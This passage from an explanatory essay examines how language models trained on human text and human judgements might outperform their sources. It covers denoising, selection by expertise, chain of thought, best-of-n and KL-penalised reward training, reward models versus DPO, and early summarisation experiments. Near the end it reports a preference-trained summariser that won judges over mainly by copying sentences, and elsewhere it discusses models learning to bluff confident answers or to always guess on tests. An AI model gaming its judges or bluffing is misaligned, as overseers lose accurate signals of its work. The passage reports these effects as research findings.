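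A simpler simulation supports the role of diversity. Five artificial experts sorted data points into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test, which shows that temperature matters for language too, but not that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text. The same effect may help explain why some fine-tuned models produce work that judges prefer to the human references.

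Zhang and colleagues write that denoising offers no evidence that a model could produce novel solutions beyond a human expert's reach. In a familiar position, the best move their weakest network could find was already the most common choice among players rated under 1000.

### Learning each subject from the people who know it

Selection can let a model outperform its sources without any change of temperature, if experts write mostly about their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer and a chemist each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so that each scores 60% on a test divided equally between the fields. If each wrote half of the text on both subjects, a model that imitated them would also score 60%. But if each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, the model would answer a legal question as the lawyer would 90% of the time and as the chemist would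 10% of the time. Its accuracy in law would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, and the same in chemistry. In this symmetrical case, the model outperforms both experts whenever each writes more than half of the text on their own subject. If each wrote 55%, the model would score 63%.

Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for this when there are two sources, a and b. Let r_a(x) be source a's average score on question x, and let g(a | x) be the share of the text on that question that a wrote. At temperature 1, the model can outperform both sources only if

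average over test questions of [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] × [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

This means each source must tend to write more about the questions it answers better. For the lawyer and the chemist, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on legal questions. On chemistry questions both differences are negative, so the product is again 0.48.

The theorem follows from the model's lead over each source. The model differs from source a only when it answers as b would, so its lead over a is the average of g(b | x) × [r_b(x) − r_a(x)]. Likewise, its lead over b is the average of g(a | x) × [r_a(x) − r_b(x)]. If the model outperforms both sources, both leads are positive, so their sum, which is the expression in the theorem, is positive too.

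The condition is necessary but not generally sufficient, because the sum can be positive when one of the leads is not. At temperature 1, an imitator cannot outperform a source who is the best in every field, even if the sum is positive. Suppose the lawyer is right 90% of the time in both fields and the chemist 30%, and the lawyer writes 90% of the text on law and half of the text on chemistry. The expression is then 0.24, which satisfies the condition, but the model is right 84% of the time on law and 60% on chemistry, or 72% overall, compared with the lawyer's 90%.

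Selection can also help where voting failed, because the model learns from the number of texts that give an answer, not the number of people who believe it. Suppose 60% of people hold a misconception and 40% know better, but those who know better write three times as much about the subject. The right answer then makes up 67% of the text, and lowering the temperature makes the model more accurate instead of less. This depends on who chooses to write, and a popular mistake about health may well appear on more web pages than its correction.

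Developers can also make training favour the more reliable annotators. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations gives every annotator equal weight. *REALM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that instead estimates each annotator's reliability while the language model learns from them. It treats each label as a blend of the best answer and a random guess, with more weight on the best answer for more expert annotators. The method requires a record of who wrote each label, but nobody has to grade the labels. Like voting, it relies on errors being random, so annotators who share a misconception could presumably receive high reliability estimates.

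### Tests with simulated experts

Abreu and colleagues tested all three effects on invented facts, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They started with about 54,500 facts, based on the online database Wikidata, that linked some 25,000 people, places and other entities. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini replace the names with fictional ones. One resulting fact is that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss.

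The team then created simulated experts. Each expert believed some of the true facts and false versions of the others, which named the wrong person or place. The team generated paragraphs from each expert's beliefs, with one simple sentence per fact, and fine-tuned GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) on them. To test the model, they gave it the beginning of a sentence about a fact and checked whether it supplied the correct ending.

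In the denoising experiment, every expert was equally likely to be right about any fact, and the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of them correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, models were about as accurate as their experts. Independent errors are the ideal case for voting, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be but doesn't measure its strength on ordinary text.

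To test selection, the team divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert more knowledgeable about some clusters than others. A setting, α, controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who knew a share s of a cluster included each fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, an expert who knew 90% of one cluster and 5% of another would include facts from them at those rates. At α = 0.8, the rates would be 92% and 24%.

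The team tried values of α from 0.8 to 1, and the model's accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own fields. With enough experts, the model became almost perfect, even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. No expert scored close to the model, though some of its success may be due to denoising, since the experts' false beliefs again came from random substitutions.

In both experiments, at least one expert usually knew the answer. The models beat the best single source by a wide margin but stayed within the sources' pooled knowledge.

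### Combining what different sources know

Sometimes no single source contains the answer to a question, but the sources together contain everything needed to work it out. For example, one expert may know who wrote a film's screenplay, and another may know which award that writer received, but neither knows which award the film's screenwriter received.

Abreu and colleagues built a test from such two-step questions. Each expert knew a single cluster of facts and made no errors. The team fine-tuned a larger model, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach it the form of the questions, they added up to 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's field. They then tested it on two-step questions that combined facts from different experts.

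The model answered correctly 34% of the time. Simply naming the most common entity of the right type for the second step would have scored 20%, so the model beat guessing by a modest 14 percentage points. It had learned the single facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Rewording the single facts in several styles raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

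The team has a theory of why the examples help. A model could memorise the answers to all 80,000 two-step examples, using one entry for each. Or it could store the single facts, in at most 54,500 entries, and learn a general rule for chaining them. If training favours simpler solutions, and the chaining rule is not too complex, the model will learn to chain. The rule then works just as well when the facts come from different experts. Given the score of 34%, real networks seem to fit this theory only in part.

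The model did much better, with accuracy rising to over 60%, when the team trained it to name the intermediate entity before answering. Written intermediate reasoning like this is known as *chain of thought*. Abreu and colleagues point out that it turns generalisation into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step. An imitator can therefore answer questions that none of its sources could, by combining steps that at least one source could have taken.

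This differs from discovering something that was not even implicit in the training text. Abreu and colleagues call that *skill discovery* and say their framework does not cover it.

### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Training a model to predict human text might also produce more than human ability because predicting what someone will write can take more skill than writing it. A person who types "10403 = 101 × 103" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them. A model given only "10403 =" has to factor the number to predict the rest. A computer can instantly multiply two primes that are several hundred digits long, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical time.

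More ordinary text can have the same property. Scientists who write up an experiment report what they measured, while a model must predict the result from the description of the method. An essayist can spend a day revising a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time. In all of these cases, better predictions continue to lower the loss after a model reaches human level.

The argument refutes the idea that abilities people lack could not help a model predict human text, but it is a much weaker reason to think that a model will acquire them. A learner's skill can remain limited even when the difficulty of its task is not. Human brains also predict what they are about to see and hear. Doing that perfectly would require a complete understanding of the physical world, but people do it only well enough to get by.

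Networks also have limited capacity, and training favours whatever lowers the loss most for the capacity it uses. Suppose that one token in ten million is part of a prime factor, and that a model's loss on each of those tokens is 10 higher if it can't factor numbers. Learning to factor would reduce its average loss by 0.000001. Slightly better guesses about common words would reduce it far more.

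Predicting a person's mistakes sometimes requires a model to understand the subject better than that person does. For example, seeing a threat in a chess game helps a model foresee that a player will miss it. But a model can predict a common spelling mistake by learning the same wrong spelling, and no amount of understanding helps it predict a truly random mistake.

### How well people and models predict text

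Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models at prediction in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web, showing them the correct token after each guess before they moved on to the next. The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

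A language model's training loss depends on the probabilities it gives to all possible next tokens, not only on which one it ranks as most likely. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed 54 participants two tokens at a time, one from the real text and one from a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the answers to estimate the loss a human predictor would have. People did worse than the small GPT-2 on this measure too.

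Both tests put people at some disadvantage. The players had little experience of how the software splits text into tokens. The gap in accuracy shrank considerably when the team counted only tokens that were whole words, though this may also be because the filter removed rare names, which models predict well. The second test depends on how well people can express their uncertainty in numbers, and some found the scoring confusing. No one has trained for years at either game, as professional chess players do. Shlegeris and colleagues nevertheless think it very unlikely that even the best people could beat models much larger than GPT-2.

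Later work supports them and suggests why. People read unpredictable words more slowly, so psychologists can use reading times to estimate how predictable a word was to the reader. In studies published between 2018 and 2021, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that this relationship has since reversed, because recent models predict words much better than readers do.

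Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, a tiny fraction of Llama 3's training text. Given the words "Two days later, the British astronomer Richard", Llama 3 assigns high probability to astronomers' surnames, including the correct one, Carrington. Models can also refer back to any earlier word in a long document, while readers forget. When a passage repeats, a model may predict the second occurrence with near certainty, but people do not. Oh and Linzen call the evidence on factual memory preliminary. If they are right, much of the models' advantage comes from having read far more than any individual and forgetting less of it, which is superhuman only in comparison with a single person.

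### Why skill at prediction may not show in the text

Shlegeris and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted text better than people did, even though it wrote much less coherently. They explain that predicting text and writing it are very different tasks. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs sensible probabilities for every continuation anyone might write, and must use many clues that don't affect whether the text makes sense. For example, a model can lower its loss by learning which websites use American spelling, without getting any better at constructing an argument.

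Hubinger and colleagues accept that models spend some of their capacity on details such as synonyms and formatting, but they do not expect this to matter much. These details are easier to learn than the larger patterns, so as less remains to be learned about them, more of the capacity should go to what the text is about. A prompt that makes the style and format clear also leaves the model fewer of these details to work out.

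A model's skill also stays hidden when the most likely text is unskilled, as with the beginner's half-finished essay. A clearer example is Maia-2, a chess network examined in *Playing Dumb* (2026). Given a position and the players' ratings, it predicts the move a human would make, including mistakes, at 11 levels of skill, from ratings below 1100 to 2000 and above. Anyone who saw it imitate only beginners would badly underestimate it, because it uses the same parameters at every level and can also predict what a strong player would do in the same position.

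### Asking for a better writer

Even if the requested level of skill determines how well a predictor performs, requesting a higher level than any in its training data may not work. Hubinger and colleagues tried this with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It replied that there was no single solution and described the problem in general terms. This was a reasonable prediction, because an article with that title would probably not contain a solution.

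When the researchers added that the text was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model's output at least included a statement that it was presenting a full solution. They acknowledge that this does not show the model was producing the best solution it could. The model was also not trained only to imitate, since OpenAI had trained it on human feedback as well. The same addition did not seem to work on a version that had only been pretrained.

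A more ambitious prompt might ask for research from the year 2050, but the training data contain no text from 2050, only text by people imagining it. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if in the present, even when told otherwise. When an earlier version was asked whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Its answers were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when the date was 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a model would be less likely to treat a request for a future article from a reliable site as a request for fiction or parody. They think it quite likely that suitable training could get models to make real predictions about the future, even if models do not do so by default.

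Even an excellent predictor would still have two further limits. If a prompt asks for a present-day text that no living person could plausibly have written, the model should predict something less impressive, even if it has the ability to do better. And when a text is too good for a human author, the most likely author may be a machine. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore worry about requests for superhuman work. They recommend trying a series of increasingly demanding prompts and stopping when the results no longer improve, because going further adds risk without adding ability.

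Asking a model to write like a better writer also cannot give it knowledge it lacks. Maia-3, a newer chess network described in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), represents the requested rating as a point on a line between "weak" and "strong", on a scale from 0 to 5000. It will produce a move for a rating of 4000, which is far above any human player. To do so, it can extend the trend it has learned from weaker to stronger human players, but training on human games does not correct it if that trend leads to a bad move.

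## Why training on human judgements could go further

A model trained to imitate people learns from work they have already done. When people judge a model's outputs, they can also reward work that nobody has done before, as long as the model produces it. Touvron and colleagues believe this is how language models come to surpass human annotators at some tasks. During training, a model may write something "that even the best annotators may not chart", and the annotators can still tell that it is better than the alternative, just as many people can appreciate and criticise art without being accomplished artists.

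The argument has three premises:

1. People can recognise better work than they can produce.
2. The model sometimes produces such work.
3. Training can make the model produce it more often.

If all three are true, a model's typical output can become better than anything its sources or judges would have written.

### Is judging easier than writing?

For some tasks, judging a result is clearly easier than producing one. Suppose a tourist wants to visit 40 towns once each and return to the start, using only the roads on a map. Anyone can check a proposed route (known as a Hamiltonian cycle) by tracing 40 roads, but no known method finds one quickly on every map. Lambert uses the example of comparing two backflips in his lecture slides. Most people can see which is better, though few could do one or write down an exact rule for scoring them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) likewise describes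 human feedback as particularly useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into a formula.

For other tasks, judging an answer is as hard as producing one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. To choose sensibly between two of these dates, a judge would need to know the real one, and could then have written the answer themselves. Looking the date up would help a writer as much as a judge.

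Most writing is somewhere in between. A person judging a summary of the beach post has to read the post, just as the writer does. But the judge may see at once that a draft is better because it mentions that this is the man's first ever date, even if the judge would not have thought to include that. A long technical argument is harder to judge, because a single wrong step can spoil it and the judge has to find that step.

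Kalai and colleagues also prove a relationship between judging and writing for language models themselves. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. The model "judges" a statement valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

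Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it is usually small after pretraining. When possible errors far outnumber valid statements, a model that misjudges 10% of the test must therefore make errors in at least about 20% of its output. In this sense, writing is harder than judging. But the theorem compares a model's writing with its own judging, so it does not establish that people can judge work beyond their own ability. The test also uses random errors, which are easier to spot than the plausible ones a judge faces in practice.

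### Do good drafts turn up?

A judge can only choose among the drafts the model writes, so the gains from judging depend on coverage, which is whether the starting model gives good outputs enough probability for them to turn up when it is sampled. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n drafts and the judge picks the best one. Suppose one draft in five beats the human reference. The chance that eight drafts all fail to beat it is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so a perfect judge finds a better one 83% of the time. If the model never writes a draft that beats the reference, sampling more drafts won't help.

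| Drafts (n) | One draft in 5 beats the reference | One in 1,000 does | None does | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.19 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.8% | 0% | 1.20 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 6% | 0% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0% | 5.91 |

The last column is the KL divergence between the selected drafts and the model's ordinary ones:

KL cost = log n − (n − 1)/n

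To derive this, let u be the share of the model's drafts that a given draft outscores. For a single random draft, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n, values near 1 are more likely, and the density at u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 drafts must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the winning drafts. That equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. (The formula assumes that drafts never tie. If they can, the cost is lower.)

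The divergence from the original distribution rises slowly, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in n. Selection therefore changes the distribution only modestly, and no draft becomes more than n times as likely as before. Best-of-n is thus an efficient way to use good drafts that are fairly common, but a poor way to find very rare ones.

A model trained on many people's work often has reasonable coverage. For example, if the imitator of Anna and Ben made enough attempts at each quiz question and a judge picked out the right answers, it would outscore them both. But coverage is a constraint in practice. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports that methods using feedback on a model's own outputs significantly outperformed those using only a fixed dataset, but that the quality and diversity of those outputs often limit such methods.

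Zhao and colleagues distinguish *effective support expansion*, which makes useful outputs easier for a model to reach, from *policy reshaping*, which improves the choice among outputs it can already reach. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can do either, while training on a fixed set of comparisons usually reshapes the policy. This is one reason developers tend to fine-tune on demonstrations first.

### How far training can shift the probabilities

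Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can shift the probabilities much further than best-of-n. For a given prompt, it looks for the distribution P that maximises

average over P of [r(y) − β log(P(y) / P₀(y))]

where P₀ is again the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution as

P\*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log(P\*(y)/P₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the quantity to be maximised cancels P₀ and leaves

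β log Z − β × KL(P ‖ P\*)

The first term does not depend on P. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P\*, so P\* is the best choice.

The formula only reweights the starting model's outputs, so an output that starts with zero probability stays there, however high its score. But the reweighting can be large. With the penalty weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, a score lead of 0.5 multiplies an output's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the starting model wrote an excellent summary once in 10,000 attempts, and all its other summaries scored 0.5 lower, the best model would write the excellent one 69% of the time.

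If the excellent summary had a starting probability of one in a billion, the same lead would raise it only to 0.002%. A lead of 1 would raise it to 33%, but real training might never reach that figure. Training scores only the outputs it samples, and a run that sampled a million summaries of the post would have only a 0.1% chance of including this one.

Partial credit makes the search easier. Suppose the summary is rare because it combines three good choices, each of which the model makes once in 1,000 attempts. If the reward model gives credit for each choice separately, training can learn them one at a time, because a draft with at least one of them turns up about once in 330 attempts. The final summary may then be one that nobody would have seen by sampling the starting model. (Whether reward training in practice does more than reweight is a separate question, and researchers disagree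 about it.)

### Judges who make mistakes

An imperfect judge can still improve a model's output. Suppose the model writes two independent drafts, each with a 50% chance of being good, and a judge who sees one good and one bad draft picks the good one 70% of the time. Both drafts are good in 25% of cases, and exactly one is good in 50%. Selection therefore raises the share of good outputs from 50% to 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 60%. A perfect judge would raise it to 75%.

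If the model learns to produce good drafts 60% of the time, the same judge can raise the share again, to 70%. After five such rounds, the share would be 90%. By contrast, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 keeps making mistakes as often as its demonstrators did. Random errors therefore do less harm in judgements than in demonstrations. A reward model can also be more accurate than any single judge, because fitting it to many judgements averages out their random mistakes, much as low-temperature sampling does for an imitator.

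This depends on the mistakes being random. If the judge were always wrong about the same 30% of posts, the first round would still reach 60%, but later rounds would never get past 70%.

### Learning what to avoid

Comparisons also show the model what people reject, which demonstrations don't. When training raises the probability of a demonstrated summary, other outputs must lose probability, but the demonstration doesn't indicate which should lose the most. For example, if the writer used "beach", the demonstration doesn't show that "cinema" would be a worse choice than "sea". A judge who rejects a summary because it says "cinema" provides evidence against that mistake.

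DPO uses this evidence directly by lowering the probability of the rejected output. The strength of each update is σ(rejected score − preferred score), which is 0.88 when the rejected output scores 2 higher than the preferred one and 0.12 when it scores 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. This is probably because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so unweighted updates could keep lowering the probability of outputs the model already avoids.

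Rejected examples are most useful when the model wrote them. Demonstrations seldom address mistakes that human writers would not make, but a judge can reject the model's answers whenever they contain such mistakes. Touvron and colleagues observed that their models' worst answers gradually disappeared during preference training. They also suggested that annotators disagree less when comparing answers than when writing them.

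The value of rejected examples is harder to isolate in experiments. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generators, concludes that training only on preferred images cannot make full use of the information in preference pairs. But in its results on a fixed dataset, training only on preferred images beat DPO, which also uses the rejected ones, on four of five measures, though on one of them the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. The paper's new method, which uses pairs generated by the current model, scored best on all five. Collecting comparisons on the model's own outputs seems to have mattered more here than including rejected images.

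### Claiming to know things

In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a more specific argument against relying on demonstrations. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he attributed some false answers to models completing a pattern without expressing their uncertainty. Goldberg (2023) had been puzzled about why demonstrations should not be enough, but found Schulman's argument persuasive in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

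The right demonstration depends on which facts the model has learned, and the demonstrator can't see that. Suppose a demonstrator correctly answers an obscure question, and the model has not learned the fact. Fine-tuning makes the answer more probable. The model may store the new fact, but over thousands of such examples it can also learn to give specific, confident answers whether or not it has the information. If demonstrators are asked to write "I don't know" more often, the model may instead learn to give that response even to questions it could answer.

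Scoring the model's own answers avoids this problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is above 75%, so the best policy is to answer above that threshold and otherwise to say "I don't know". The person or program doing the scoring needs the right answer, but no information about what the model has learned. The model needs some internal signal of its own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models' internal activity helps predict whether their answers are accurate.

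Kalai and colleagues' theory supports part of Schulman's argument. They show that ordinary pretraining leads to false statements even when the training text contains no errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The paper cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced false answers but later increased them. We would expect this if demonstrations can teach a model to bluff. It also cites studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced false answers.

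(The bound for arbitrary facts comes from earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, which used a different definition of error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework has no notion of truth, and counts any statement absent from the source documents as a hallucination. A true discovery would count too. Kalai and colleagues instead define errors as plausible falsehoods.)

The same paper also shows that scoring can make the problem worse. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help, so a model optimised for such tests should always guess. Judges who prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance would presumably have the same effect. Demonstrations can teach a model to admit ignorance if developers first test which questions it can answer and then write "I don't know" only for the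 others. This training needs information about the model's own answers, and comparisons are one way to collect it.

### Why fit a reward model first?

Standard RLHF uses human comparisons to train a reward model, then uses that model's scores to train the language model. This usually works better than training the language model directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, even though Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent under idealised conditions. They also point out that the extra step can't add information, because everything in the reward model came from the comparisons, and no person judges the new summaries that the language model generates for it to score.

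To check that this advantage was real, they trained models from the open Pythia family on the Reddit summarisation data by both routes. On the direct route, they trained the language model on the human comparisons. On the other, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the language model on the best and worst. They used DPO for both routes so that the optimisation method could not explain any difference. The reward model also had the same starting point as the language model and was trained on the same human comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the results.

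Training through the reward model outperformed direct training by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the team used all the comparisons or only a fraction. It even improved models that had already been trained directly on the same comparisons. A second pass of direct training did not close the gap. The advantage also appeared when the team replaced GPT-4o's verdicts with a mathematical measure of how well each model fitted the comparisons while staying close to its starting point.

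The team then examined five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the model's current outputs is more valuable | The feedback came from a reward model that had learned only from the old comparisons |
| The reward model route keeps the model closer to its starting point | Both routes used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of posts barely improved the results |
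| Reward models can make better use of varied data | The benefit persisted when all the summaries in the data came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | They were also more accurate on familiar text, which this does not explain |

Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute, but they prefer the explanation that judging is simpler to learn than generating. In a maze, for example, a model can recognise a good route just by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce one it has to know which way to turn at every junction. The same comparisons may be enough for a model to learn how to check a route but not how to find one.

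On this view, a neural network trained on limited data tends to find a relatively simple reward model that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the language models that do well according to some simple reward model, while direct training searches all of them. Fitting a reward model first adds no information, but it excludes many complicated language models that fit the available comparisons and would fail on new posts. The team prove that direct training would give the same result if it were restricted to the same smaller set, but they know of no convenient way to do this without first fitting a reward model.

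DPO still faces this difficulty because its implied score is a sum over tokens, so the model has to learn how each partial summary affects everything that could follow it. An ordinary reward model only has to score the finished summary. Converting a rule for scoring finished summaries into a rule for choosing each token is computationally hard, and DPO has to learn the result from the comparisons alone.

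This explanation is about how easily a network learns to judge from data, not how easily people judge. Other theory also supports this explanation. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, cites a theorem about imitating experts who solve the same task in different ways. The imitator's shortfall shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of expert data, while the error of a learned judge shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Four times as much data would then, at best, halve the imitator's shortfall, but it would cut the judge's error to about a quarter.

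### Testing the explanation

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be good enough. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the language model chose the best of n summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the language model, and that much larger ones did no better.

They also predicted that the advantage would disappear if judging became as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways. In one experiment, the models wrote two-word summaries, so choosing each word should have been about as simple as scoring the result. The reward model route improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

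The other experiment replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, an automatic score that measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with the human reference. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would need the reference for every post, but a model that had the references could write them out. Using a reward model brought no improvement in this experiment.

These are good tests because the predictions could easily have failed, but neither fully isolates the cause. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, so direct training may already have been close to the best possible result. In the ROUGE-L test, a second pass of direct training still raised the score slightly, so there was some room left. But a reward model that failed to learn ROUGE-L would also have produced no gain. All the experiments used summarisation, and GPT-4o stood in for human judges in most of them.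 The team claims only that, of the explanations they considered, they found the least evidence against this one. It also predicts a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations, which the team did not test.

### Later replies

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge one part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They agree that the scores implied by a language model's probabilities tend to rank answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model does. But they deny that this is because the language model has to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them.

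They prove that ranking answers correctly doesn't guarantee writing correct ones. A language model's implied scores can put every right answer ahead of every wrong one by a margin of δ even if training has raised its chance of writing a right answer by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that started with one chance in a trillion of writing a right answer could therefore rank every right answer above every wrong one and still have less than one chance in 40 million of writing a right one.

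The experiment trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid, where a valid route visits every point once. Using its implied scores, the model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. When asked to write routes, it did not produce a single valid one. This is also an example of poor coverage, since the model could judge routes almost perfectly but had no good drafts to choose from.

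Razin and colleagues instead blame the implied scores' dependence on particular words. In one experiment, they trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and then reworded the answers. Ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implied scores were right only about 2% of the time. But when the subject changed, for example from general conversation to mathematics or code, the implied scores did as well as ordinary reward models or better.

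This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why DPO's implied scores are less accurate, but the case for a separate reward model largely stands. If direct training can teach a model to judge without teaching it to write, a further stage that samples outputs and rewards the good ones can still improve its writing.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that either RLHF or DPO can do better. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences but the language model can't represent the ideal way of writing, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If the language model is flexible enough and the reward model is not, DPO does at least as well, because RLHF loses information at the reward model. When neither model is flexible enough, the result depends on which method learns the better scores.

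They also show that the reward model route can need less data. Suppose 1,000 features of a text could affect its quality, but only 50 do. In a simplified two-token task, the error of DPO's scores is proportional to 1,000/n, where n is the number of comparisons. A reward model that exploits the small number of relevant features has an error proportional to 50 × log(1,000)/n, or about 345/n. DPO cannot exploit it because its token-by-token scores mix people's preferences with the starting model's probabilities. The proof covers only this special case, and the guarantee is weaker for a version that runs efficiently.

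In experiments by Shi and colleagues with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, RLHF did better than DPO when the reward model was accurate and the language model was restricted. DPO did better when the reward model was less accurate and the language model was unrestricted. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models had the greatest advantage over DPO's implied scores when data were scarcest. Shi and colleagues think this can reconcile earlier results that seemed to conflict. For example, Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO could beat reinforcement learning, but they used a relatively weak reward model.

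## Tests on summarisation

Summarisation is a convenient task for testing these arguments because people can compare two short summaries in about a minute, and the web has millions of human summaries for a model to imitate. In the early experiments, models trained on human preferences seemed to outperform people by a wide margin. The significance of this result for human ability depends on who wrote the human summaries and what the judges were looking for.

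### Models that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The posts came with summaries by the people who wrote them, and the articles came with the websites' bullet-point highlights. Workers at a labelling company saw four of the model's summaries of a text and picked the best. The main models learned from 60,000 such choices, which the team kept collecting during training, and were never trained on the human summaries.

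The team then tested the models on 1,024 texts of each kind, with three judges voting on each. The preference-trained model won these shares of its contests:

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 96% | 84% |
| A model fine-tuned on the human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The first three sentences of the text, which anyone can extract without a model, beat the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They also beat the trained model, so the model's 96% win rate against the human summaries is weak evidence of superhuman ability.

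The model had learned to do something similar, copying whole sentences from the text 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The copying was selective, though. On Reddit, its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with something like "hi" or "hey". Ziegler and colleagues attribute little of this to the training, because GPT-2 already skipped such openings.

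One advantage of copying is that a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The model fine-tuned on human summaries did so in only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Adding preference training to that fine-tuned model produced one that copied far less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. Judges preferred the pure copier to it 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news.

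The judges' instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so copying was the easiest way for the model to satisfy them. This doesn't explain why the judges strongly preferred copied sentences to human summaries. The researchers suspected that some judges, working quickly, had only checked whether a summary was copied and treated copying as proof of accuracy. Agreement was low. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired judges 46% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

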